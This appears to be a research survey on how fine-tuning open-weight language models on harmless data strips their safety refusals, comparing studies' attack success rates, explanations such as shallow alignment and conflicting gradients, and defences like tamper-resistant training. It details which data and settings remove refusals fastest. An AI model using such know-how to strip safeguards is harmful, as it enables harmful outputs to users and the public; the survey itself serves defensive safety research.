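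Attack success was 53% to 55% with the first method, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. It was 62% to 71% with the second method, which did worse than random selection for the version with 10,000 safety examples. Choosing examples carefully can therefore reduce the loss of safety, but more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded at these settings.

The size of the loss also depends on the test. Two other tests, StrongREJECT and WildChat, give higher scores to safer models:

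| Llama version | StrongREJECT | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 44.8 | 16.0 |
| + 10,000 safety examples | 90.5 | 64.2 |
| + 10,000 safety examples, then 100 harmless examples | 47.0 | 27.0 |

By these measures, fine-tuning removed most of the gain from the extra safety training and left the model slightly safer than Meta's original Llama. On HEx-PHI, the same kind of fine-tuning left it much less safe than the original. The original resisted 94% of the requests in HEx-PHI but fewer than half of those in StrongREJECT, so its score could fall much less on StrongREJECT.

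### LoRA slows the loss

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA at rank 32. The attack success rate on the released Llama was 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples, slightly lower than before fine-tuning, and 44.8% after 5,000. On Qwen it rose much less, from 4.5% after 100 examples to 9.1% after 5,000.

The LoRA runs used batches of 32, so training on 100 examples took only about 20 updates, while training on 5,000 took nearly 800. If a model still refuses after a short LoRA run, that is weak evidence that it would still refuse after a longer one.

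Extra safety training did not consistently make the models safer after fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples, the attack success rate was 24.5% for the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples and 11.0% for the version with 10,000, compared with 2.4% for the released model. After 5,000 examples, the version with 10,000 was the safest Llama, at 31.2%. But both Qwen versions with extra training, at 21.2% and 16.7%, were less safe than the released one. The extra training may have replaced part of Meta's and Alibaba's safety training with something less durable, though nobody has tested this explanation.

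They also tried ASAM (adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation), a way of training all the weights towards values where small further changes have little effect. After 100 examples, Qwen's attack success rate was 32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% with ordinary training. After 5,000 examples, the rate with ASAM was 60.3%, no better than with ordinary training. ASAM made little difference for the released Llama with either 100 or 5,000 examples.

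*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found far larger losses with LoRA, using rank-8 adapters trained on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. With ten examples, harmful compliance on 50 test prompts rose from 0% to 100% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 94% for Qwen2.5-3B. All seven models in the experiment reached 100% at some point, though Gemma-2-9B fell back to an average of 68% with 200 examples.

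These results are hard to reconcile with the 4.5% that Guo and colleagues measured for the same Qwen model after 100 examples. A much higher learning rate or many more passes over the data could explain some of the gap, and differences between the tests may also contribute. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama 3.1 model that Lee and colleagues tested complied with 30% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.7% in Cao and colleagues' test, and in a separate experiment it refused only 14 of 100. The released model normally refuses far more often than that, so I doubt ten harmless examples would remove nearly all refusals in ordinary use.

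### Whether safety is more fragile than knowledge

Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages safety severely and general ability only mildly. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, support the claim about general ability in some cases but not others. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Before fine-tuning, the released Llama scored 68.6% and the released Qwen 74.3%.

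| Training on Alpaca | Attack success, 100 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full-parameter | 75.4% | 55.0% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, full-parameter | 63.6% | 69.7% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Llama lost much of its knowledge during full-parameter training. After 25 updates it had lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing, and after 5,000 examples it scored close to chance. A developer who got this result would discard the model whether or not it still refused anything. The 75.4% figure therefore describes a model that rough training had damaged broadly, so it is a poor estimate of how much safety is lost in a successful adaptation.

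Two other results are better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because general ability changed little while attack success rose sharply. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen lost less than five points on MMLU, but its attack success rate rose by 56 points. Llama, trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples, lost about three points on MMLU and gained slightly on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%.

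A fairer comparison would use a skill that the model learned as recently as its extra safety training. Guo and colleagues tried this by training the models on science questions and on questions about news articles, then fine-tuning them on 100 Alpaca examples. But Llama scored 92.6% on the science questions before that training and 90.9% after it, so it had no gain to lose. The clearest case is Qwen on the news questions. Its score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 with training and fell only to 37.9 after fine-tuning, so it kept most of the gain. That fits their conclusion, but it is a single result.

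Broad damage also makes safety scores harder to interpret. A judge model may label an answer harmful even if its instructions are too confused to use. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for tying safety measurements to what a model can still do. Reporting MMLU beside attack success is a simple first step.

### Bringing refusals back with ten examples

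Restoring the lost refusals took few examples. Guo and colleagues took the models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples and trained them on ten safety examples, which reduced attack success to 0% in both families. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Even without further training, making the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000. The phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the models had probably kept much of what they needed in order to refuse them.

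The repair did not restore general ability. A Llama version that scored 30.6% on MMLU after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples scored 32.7% after the repair. In two cases, the repair lowered BoolQ scores, by 11 and 13 points.

Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is a more important gap. Five passes over ten examples in batches of eight make about ten updates. In the Arabic study by Zbib and colleagues, that much training on refusals alone was enough to cause severe over-refusal in most of the models. A repaired model with 0% attack success may have learned to refuse harmful requests again, or it may be refusing nearly everything. MMLU can't distinguish these cases, because its multiple-choice format gives the model little chance to refuse. The same doubt applies to the models' 0% scores after their extra safety training.

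### A model for telecommunications

Fine-tuning a model to teach it about a company's industry is a more realistic case than fine-tuning it on 100 general instructions. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on telecommunications questions and answers drawn from technical standards and engineering practice, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 32. They apparently used LoRA, since two of the repairs they tested change LoRA adapters.

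The three datasets contain about 64, 6,400 and 480,000 training examples after a fifth of each is set aside for testing. Training on them takes 10, 1,000 and 30,000 updates respectively. The rates below are for HEx-PHI, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Training data | Updates | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 7.9% | 11.5% |
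| TSpecLLM | 10 | 7.3% | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| TeleQnA | 1,000 | 7.5% | 11.8% | 15.8% |
| TeleData | 30,000 | 20.1% | 14.1% | 26.3% |

Every model became less safe, but none came near the 60% to 80% that Guo and colleagues reported for full-parameter training. The adaptation also worked, raising Llama 3.1's accuracy on TeleQnA from 42.3% to 67.8%, so a company might deploy these models.

Ten updates on 64 examples reduced safety about as much as 1,000 updates on 6,400. A small dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss, although a three-point increase on a few hundred prompts could be partly due to chance.

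General tests can also miss the harmful requests that matter most in a particular industry. Djuhera and colleagues wrote 125 such requests for telecommunications, including one for instructions on destroying a public base station. After training on TeleData, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 22.0% of them, up from 5.5%. Its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a general test, rose by only about six percentage points.

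The study also tested two published telecom models that other researchers had made by continual pretraining, meaning more next-word prediction on a large collection of industry documents. These models gave harmful answers to 73.0% and 88.5% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 6.9% and 3.0% for the official chat models. Djuhera and colleagues call the difference a loss of safety, but the telecom models mostly lacked refusals because nobody had trained them to refuse. Continual pretraining starts from a model that has had no safety post-training, and the instruction data used afterwards contained no safety examples. A model built from pretrained weights therefore needs safety training of its own.

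### What makes the loss large or small

The three recent studies that report detailed settings all include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results can be compared, but only roughly. Cao and colleagues used different harmful requests from the other two, and each study used its own judge.

| Study | Method and data | Updates | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Full-parameter, 100 Alpaca examples | 25 | 6.2% | 75.4% |
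| Cao and colleagues | Full-parameter, 1,600 Alpaca examples | 200 | 0.7% | 74–83% |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples | about 20 | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | LoRA, 1,600 Alpaca examples | 200 | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA, 5,000 Alpaca examples | nearly 800 | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | LoRA, 1,600 GSM8K examples | 200 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Probably LoRA, 480,000 TeleData examples | 30,000 | 7.9% | 14.1% |

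Full-parameter training is riskier than LoRA. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on the same three sets of instructions and for the same number of updates. Averaged over nine runs each, harmful compliance for Llama 3.1 was 44% with LoRA and 76% with full-parameter training. For Qwen3-8B, it was 27% with LoRA and 52% with full-parameter training. The two methods used different learning rates, as they normally do.

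The kind of data matters at least as much. Fine-tuning with LoRA on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven chat models. Dolly did so in 18 runs, and Code-Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, in 15. Harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 percentage points with Alpaca and with Dolly, and by 15 with Code-Alpaca. Training on GSM8K's math problems or MedQA's medical exam questions changed it by no more than a few points in most models. The telecom results fall in between. Llama 3.1 lost less safety after 30,000 updates on telecom questions than after 200 on Alpaca.

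Fine-tuning on narrow data can still weaken safety, though. Training on GSM8K raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B from 1.0% to between 24% and 36%, depending on the seed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on MedQA weakened refusals in Llama 3.1, although the same model kept them after MedQA training in Cao and colleagues' experiment. A narrow subject is a reason to expect a smaller loss of safety, but the fine-tuned model still needs to be tested.

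Most of the safety loss happens early in fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues tested one copy from each LoRA setting partway through training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 25 updates, 18 after 50 and 22 after all 200. Most of the increase came within the first 400 examples, so stopping a run halfway would have prevented very little of it.

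The loss of safety also varies a good deal between models. Ministral-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 24% to 64–68% after LoRA training on Alpaca, while Gemma-3-12B's rose from 7% to 18–24%.

Model size may matter too. Across the three instruction datasets, average harmful compliance after LoRA training was 27% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 19% for the 14-billion one and 17% for the 32-billion one. If the pattern holds for smaller models, those with 1 to 4 billion parameters would lose more safety than any of these, but there is little evidence at that size. The smallest safety-trained model in the detailed comparisons has 7 billion parameters, and the 3-billion Qwen in *Skin-Deep* took a test that nearly every model failed. A developer who fine-tunes a model like Phi-4-mini has no reliable published figure for the likely loss and would have to measure it.

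## Why refusals are lost so easily

It isn't obvious why training on Alpaca should make a model give advice on robbing banks, since the dataset contains none. Researchers have proposed six main explanations. Nearly all of them can account for refusals disappearing within a few dozen updates, so the speed of the loss doesn't help distinguish between them. More specific tests do, though several provide weaker evidence than they seem to.

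### Refusals depend on the opening words

Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, even a model without safety training will usually continue with a refusal. When the researchers made the pretrained Llama-2-7B start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

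A model can therefore reach a low attack success rate by learning only how to begin. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

π(h | x) = π(first token of h | x) × π(rest of h | x, first token of h)

If safety training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor is still 1. SFT and RLHF do little to change the second factor. In SFT, people don't write example refusals that begin with part of a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful text that the reward model would penalise.

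Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's token probabilities with the pretrained model's at each position in a set of harmful answers. The two differed far more in the first few tokens than later. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. Models trained with DPO seem to have the same weakness. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), standard DPO suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 only about a third as strongly as a staged version of the training did.

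Harmless data can disturb these opening tokens because chat models learn to start ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while answers in task datasets usually begin directly with the content. The model assigns these direct openings low probability, so they produce the largest changes to the weights, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these changes also alter the openings of refusals. The timing is consistent with this. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations and their summaries, raised attack success from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 updates, but only to 25.5% after more than 600.

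If the opening tokens are the weak point, protecting them should protect refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training loss that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens. They combined it with warm-up, which starts the learning rate near zero and raises it over the first 10 updates. An appendix to their paper separates the effects of the loss and warm-up.

| Fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success after SAMSum | Attack success after 100 harmful examples |
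|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 3.8% | 89.4% |
| Protected opening, no warm-up | 23.1% | 29.1% |
| Protected opening, with warm-up | 3.2% | 4.6% |

With harmful data, most of the improvement came from protecting the opening. With SAMSum, nearly all of it came from warm-up, and protecting the opening had almost no effect by itself. On a third dataset, which teaches database queries, either measure was enough. So poor optimiser settings explain the results on harmless data at least as well as the opening-words explanation does. Both explanations could be true, since warm-up shrinks the early updates and those updates are largest at the opening tokens.

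### Some harmless examples push the weights the wrong way

Each training example has a gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that changes the loss on that example fastest. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones. Their reasoning starts from an approximation for one small training step on an example z, and its effect on a different example z′:

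fall in loss on z′ ≈ η × g(z) · g(z′)

Here g is an example's gradient and η is the learning rate. The dot product g(z) · g(z′) is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If z is a harmless list of party games and z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a positive product means that training on the list makes the harmful answer more likely.

The researchers separately averaged the gradients for harmful answers (g_harm) and safe answers (g_safe) to the same ten harmful requests. They then scored every harmless example by g · g_harm − g · g_safe, where g is the example's gradient, using only the first ten tokens of each answer because these were the most informative.

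They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful requests. Attack success was 66.5% with the highest-scoring examples, 13.0% with random ones and 3.8% with the lowest-scoring. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. Many of the riskiest harmless examples were lists or arithmetic. The format seems to matter, because rewriting the answers to 100 random examples as lists raised attack success from 13.0% to 55.5%. Lists begin with "1.", as do many harmful sets of instructions, including the bank-robbery plan from Cao and colleagues' Alpaca copy. More generally, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that learning to answer harmless requests a model once refused can weaken its refusal of harmful ones.

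But conflicting gradients can't be the whole explanation. Random Alpaca examples had a slightly negative average similarity to the harmful gradients (−0.04, compared with 0.05 for lists), yet training on them raised attack success from zero to 13.0%. An example's risk also seems to depend on the training settings. He and colleagues found that training on 100 random GSM8K problems raised attack success to 41.0%. Qi and colleagues trained the same Llama model on GSM8K with a lower learning rate and larger batches, and got 3.3% on a different test.

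Guo and colleagues tested whether conflicting gradients explain the loss of safety by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Attack success was still above 52%. They conclude that conflicting gradients worsen the loss but are not necessary for it.

Their ranking may not have found the right examples, though. They describe comparing each example only with harmful ones, not with safe answers. He and colleagues had tried that simpler ranking, and it failed. The supposedly safest 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the supposedly riskiest. The rate dropped to 3.8% only when they added the safe answers. The other ranking method Guo and colleagues used may be a poor guide too, since its safest examples did worse than random ones for one version of the model. The fair test would be to run the two-sided ranking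 on Llama 3.1 with their settings, which nobody has done yet.

### The late layers stop turning recognition into refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer updates an internal state. A final step turns the last state into token probabilities. Under their proposal, fine-tuning preserves the recognition in earlier layers but breaks its link to refusal in the last few. The researchers looked for evidence in the weights and the internal states.

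For the weights, they measured curvature, meaning how strongly refusals react to small changes. They took 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the target answers, calculated the gradient g of each refusal's log-probability, and averaged the products g gᵀ into a matrix called the empirical Fisher matrix. They did this separately for each block of weights. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, describes the most sensitive direction. If fine-tuning moves the weights a small distance α in that direction, then

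change in refusal behaviour ≈ ½ × λ × α²

Refusals depended on fewer directions than knowledge did. The single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions, and the gap was wider near the output. Extra safety training made refusals less sensitive to small changes, cutting λ by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised λ for refusals by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, while lowering it further in most middle layers. For science questions, λ in the last layer rose by a factor of only 1.2.

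The 11.2-fold increase in curvature may be a result of weakened refusals rather than their cause. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is small when the model is almost certain to refuse and tends to grow as refusal becomes less likely. The measured curvature would therefore tend to fall during safety training and rise after refusals had weakened, whatever weakened them. This doesn't explain why the increase appears mainly at the end of the network, so the location of the increase is more informative than its size.

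Guo and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the state after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, which gives an early reading of what the model is about to write. They defined the refusal margin as the score of the strongest refusing opening token minus that of the strongest compliant one. In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive in the late layers. In the fine-tuned copy, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive.

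They then used activation patching, which tests whether a particular internal state causes a behaviour. It works like this:

1. Run the same harmful prompt through the safety-trained model and the fine-tuned copy.
2. At one layer, replace the copy's state at the first position of the answer with the safety-trained model's state.
3. Let the copy finish its calculation, and see how much of the lost refusal margin comes back.

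Guo and colleagues recovered 96.9% of the gap in margin between the safety-trained model and the copy by patching the final layer from the first into the second. For example, if the margins were 5 in the safety-trained model and −3 in the copy (invented numbers), the patch would raise the copy's margin to about 4.75. The reverse patch, from the copy into the safety-trained model, made the margin negative.

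The 96.9% was nearly guaranteed, whatever caused the lost refusals, because only the output step comes after the final layer. Replacing the final state therefore replaces almost everything that determines the next token. The results for earlier layers are better evidence. Patching those layers recovered less of the margin, which suggests that the copy's later layers turned a state that would have led to refusal into one that led to compliance. However, the patch covered only one position, so later layers could still draw on the copy's own states for the rest of the prompt, which complicates this interpretation.

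Other findings support the idea that recognition survives. Cao and colleagues report in their paper's title that harmfulness "remains linearly decodable", meaning that a simple classifier can still detect from a fine-tuned model's internal states whether a request is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can indicate harm even while the model is writing a harmful answer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the answer, and it grew stronger as the answer got longer. Guo and colleagues' quick repairs with ten safety examples also fit this account, if the repaired models were not simply refusing everything.

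### Models drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that fine-tuning after safety training lets them return towards what they learned in pretraining. Their theorem treats a language model as a way of compressing data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. The model compresses a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller new dataset together. As the new dataset grows, the compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as that of the pretraining data, where k is the ratio of the pretraining dataset's size to the alignment dataset's size.

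Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and safety training to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the weaker spring stretches further. If pretraining used a million times as much data as safety training, new data would disturb the safety training about a million times as much as it disturbs the pretraining.

The theorem makes the simplifying assumption that each dataset follows a particular statistical distribution. It also describes a model fitted to all the data at once, whereas real models learn from the datasets in sequence. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real models behave as the theorem predicts.

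Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning and trained each to imitate another. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower training loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny. They also trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop in safety was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

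The second experiment used unsafe answers, so it can't show whether the models were returning to their pretrained behavior or learning from the new data. Results with harmless data mostly show the opposite. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama and Qwen on 100 Alpaca examples, both models kept more of their safety if they had first been trained on 10,000 extra safety examples rather than 256. Cao and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models lost less safety than smaller ones.

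A model that returned to its pretrained behavior would also keep some refusals, since pretrained models refuse a fair share of harmful requests. One of Guo and colleagues' Llama versions reached an attack success rate of 85.7%, which may be higher than the pretrained model's, but they didn't test that model. Testing it would be an easy way to check the elasticity account.

### Curvature bends training towards safety

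*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain why fine-tuning harms safety. The harm is surprising because, if refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space, most fine-tuning should miss them. For example, if 100 directions matter in a model with 8 billion weights, a random update would have, on average, only one 80-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

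They show that it must suffer if three conditions hold:

- A few directions have high curvature for safety, so small movements along them do a lot of damage.
- At the start, the gradient of the new task has almost no component in those directions.
- The new task's own curvature turns its gradient towards those directions as training proceeds.

The third condition is the important one. Let t be the training time. At the start, the weights aren't moving in the sensitive directions at all. But the task's gradient changes as the weights move, and this gives it a component in the sensitive directions that grows as γt, where γ measures how strongly the task's curvature couples to safety. The weights therefore accelerate into those directions, as a dropped ball accelerates from rest, and by time t they have moved ½γt². Putting this distance into the curvature formula gives

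loss of safety ≈ ½ × λ × (½γt²)² = ⅛ × λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. The law applies only early in training and to small movements. In its simplest form, the proof also assumes the model behaves perfectly safely before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues argue that their result exposes a flaw in defences that identify the sensitive directions once, at the start, and block updates along them.

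The law predicts that damage starts slowly and then accelerates, but the evidence is mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, saw roughly this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful data to find a "danger direction", then tracked how far harmless training moved the weights along it. As the weights moved the first six units, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models have a safe region around their original weights and deteriorate quickly once they leave it.

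In most other runs, safety falls fastest at the start. On SAMSum, most of the rise in Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success came within 10 updates, and Cao and colleagues' models lost safety fastest in the first 50. The fourth-power phase could be over by then, especially at a high learning rate, but the law would then cover only a handful of updates and have little practical use.

Two other findings fit the theory poorly. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made refusals less sensitive to small weight changes, and that the sharp curvature appeared only after fine-tuning. He and colleagues found that lists and math problems share some direction with harmful examples from the first step, so the second condition may not hold for those data.

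### Safety data that resembles the task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that refusals are more fragile when the developer's original safety examples resemble the data that someone later uses for fine-tuning.

Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did their own safety training. They taught the pretrained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions using 52,000 conversations and mixed in 5,000 safe answers to harmful prompts from BeaverTails. They made different versions of the model by choosing the 5,000 examples most similar to the later task, the least similar, or a random set. Two examples count as similar if the model's internal states at the end of their answers point in nearly the same direction. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca or SAMSum.

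| Safety data | Harmful answers after Alpaca | Harmful answers after SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar to the task | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar to the task | 39.7% | 35.7% |

The order is as predicted, but the differences are only 3 to 5 points, no larger than those that changing the random seed typically produced in Cao and colleagues' study. With 1,000 safety examples instead of 5,000, the random set did worst on Alpaca, at 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for the most similar set. The abstract reports a larger effect, of up to 10.33 points, but in the Alpaca results a gap that large appears only when the researchers also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

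The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained on 1,000 random safety examples gave harmful answers 56.3% of the time, compared with 41.3% for 5,000 examples and 32.3% for all of the roughly 7,800 available. This is further evidence against the elastic account, in which more safety training makes safety fall faster and further.

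A developer of a general-purpose model would also find the similarity result hard to use, because they would need to know the later task in advance. Hsiung and colleagues see it mainly as a tool for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service. These companies could compare a customer's data with the safety data behind several models and recommend the model whose safety data is least similar.

### Which explanations fit together

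The accounts based on opening words, conflicting examples and late layers may describe the same event. The model's last layers produce the first token of an answer, and Guo and colleagues measured refusal margins and applied their patches at that position. A change to opening words alone could therefore look like a failure of the late layers. The riskiest examples in the study by He and colleagues include answers that start with "1.", which would push the model towards a compliant opening. All of this is consistent with a model that still recognises harmful requests.

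The similarity account is compatible with these, since it concerns how durable the refusals were before anyone fine-tuned the model. In He and colleagues' account of conflicting gradients, the first update does damage, while in Springer and colleagues' curvature theory it does almost none. Both could be right for different data, if lists do harm immediately and less closely related tasks do it later. The elastic account is the hardest to reconcile with the results on harmless data, at least in its claim that safety training fades faster when there is more of it.

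The explanations also lead to different predictions, which future experiments could check:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | Protecting the first few tokens preserves refusals | Refusals disappear although the opening tokens' probabilities barely change |
| Conflicting examples | Removing the right examples prevents most of the loss | The two-sided ranking's safest examples still do severe damage in newer models |
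| Late layers | A little training restores refusals of harmful requests without over-refusal | The repaired model refuses harmless requests just as often |
| Drift towards pretraining | Fine-tuned models approach the pretrained model's rate of harmful answers | Fine-tuned models go well past that rate |
| Curvature | Damage starts slowly, then accelerates, even if the first updates avoid the sensitive directions | Damage is fastest from the first update, even at a low learning rate |
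| Similar safety data | Safety data unlike the task lasts longer | The difference disappears when researchers repeat the runs with several seeds |

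## Training a model so that its safeguards last

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) focuses on protections that the developer trains into the weights before release, because people who fine-tune an open model can skip any protections meant to be applied during fine-tuning.

The developer can choose a training method for its durability, extend refusals beyond the opening words, train against simulated fine-tuning, leave dangerous material out of pretraining, or teach safety during pretraining. Several of these approaches have looked much weaker when other researchers repeated the tests.

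### Whether SFT, DPO or RLHF lasts longest

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model separately with SFT, DPO and RLHF on the same safety data, then fine-tuned each version and counted the remaining refusals. Guo and colleagues came closest, but they had no RLHF version. Their SFT and DPO versions of Llama 3.1 both lost most of their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

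*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares training methods but doesn't measure whether refusals survive further fine-tuning. The researchers trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with SFT, with SFT on written safety reasoning, and with ORPO. The method changed how the models computed refusals internally. No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals: refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. Refusals that depend on fewer components might be easier to lose in fine-tuning, but testing this would require fine-tuning these models further.

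*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but only on how well the trained models balance safety against over-refusal. Its SFT results depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of examples or the amount of compute, so a comparison that uses only one learning rate could mistake poor settings for a poor method. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), the benefit of SFT also depended heavily on the dataset. One set of reasoning examples made models safer, while two others did little or made them less safe.

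A good experiment would apply every method to the same pretrained model, using the same requests. It would train the versions until they matched one another in how often they refused harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones, then fine-tune each on the same data with several seeds. The safety training data still couldn't match exactly, because RLHF uses answers that the model writes during training. The PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO versions of LLaMA-7B that Janiak and colleagues trained would be a useful starting point, since they started from the same model and share a data mixture.

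Results from Hossain and colleagues illustrate why comparing released model families can't replace this experiment. They deliberately tried to remove safeguards from pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models, then scored the answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Averaged over these attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its pretrained version 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions scored higher than the pretrained ones, most clearly at 1 billion parameters.

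The two families gave different results, which is evidence against the idea that post-training in general makes models more durable. The difference between the two Llama versions didn't seem to come from refusals. Both refused about equally often after the attacks, but the post-trained one wrote better answers when it complied. The families also differ in pretraining data, amount of safety data and distillation, and many developers apply several methods in sequence. Developers therefore can't use a difference between Llama and Qwen to choose between DPO and RLHF.

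### Refusals that begin after a bad start

If safety training mainly changes an answer's first few tokens, one remedy is to teach the model to refuse after it has begun to comply. Xue and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, from the 2024 paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues. The developer adds a short compliant phrase before the refusal in an ordinary safety example. The answer to a request for a burglary guide might then read "Sure, here is a guide. I can't help with breaking into a house."

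Training minimises a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on refusals after a compliant opening) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless requests)

α ranges from 0 to 1, and a larger value puts more weight on safety but may make the model less useful. The aim is to lower the chance that an answer that starts badly will continue badly.

SFT with augmented data does seem to affect more of the answer. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) compared each trained model's token probabilities with the original model's on harmful requests. SFT with augmented data changed the probabilities fairly evenly across early and late positions, while DPO mainly changed those of the first few tokens. After a harmful opening, the DPO model was less likely than the original model to switch to safe wording. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO can lower the probability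 of both the preferred and the rejected answer.

Deeper refusals may still not survive fine-tuning. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, LoRA training on Alpaca quickly undid them in Gemma-2-9B, even at a tenth of the learning rate used in the telecommunications study. The test is severe because the model has to recover from answers that already contain a long stretch of harmful text, so it doesn't show how quickly the model would stop refusing ordinary harmful requests.

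The paper proposes a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and triggers a refusal when it detects harm. After 1,000 updates on Alpaca, this method still produced refusals more than 99% of the time, even when the answer began with 100 tokens of harmful text. But the classifier runs alongside the model, so an attacker can leave it out.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training makes later fine-tuning part of the developer's own training. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a prominent version, called TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR first builds a safeguard into the model, then strengthens it by repeating four steps:

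1. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it as an attacker might.
2. Measure how far the copy has regained the blocked behaviour.
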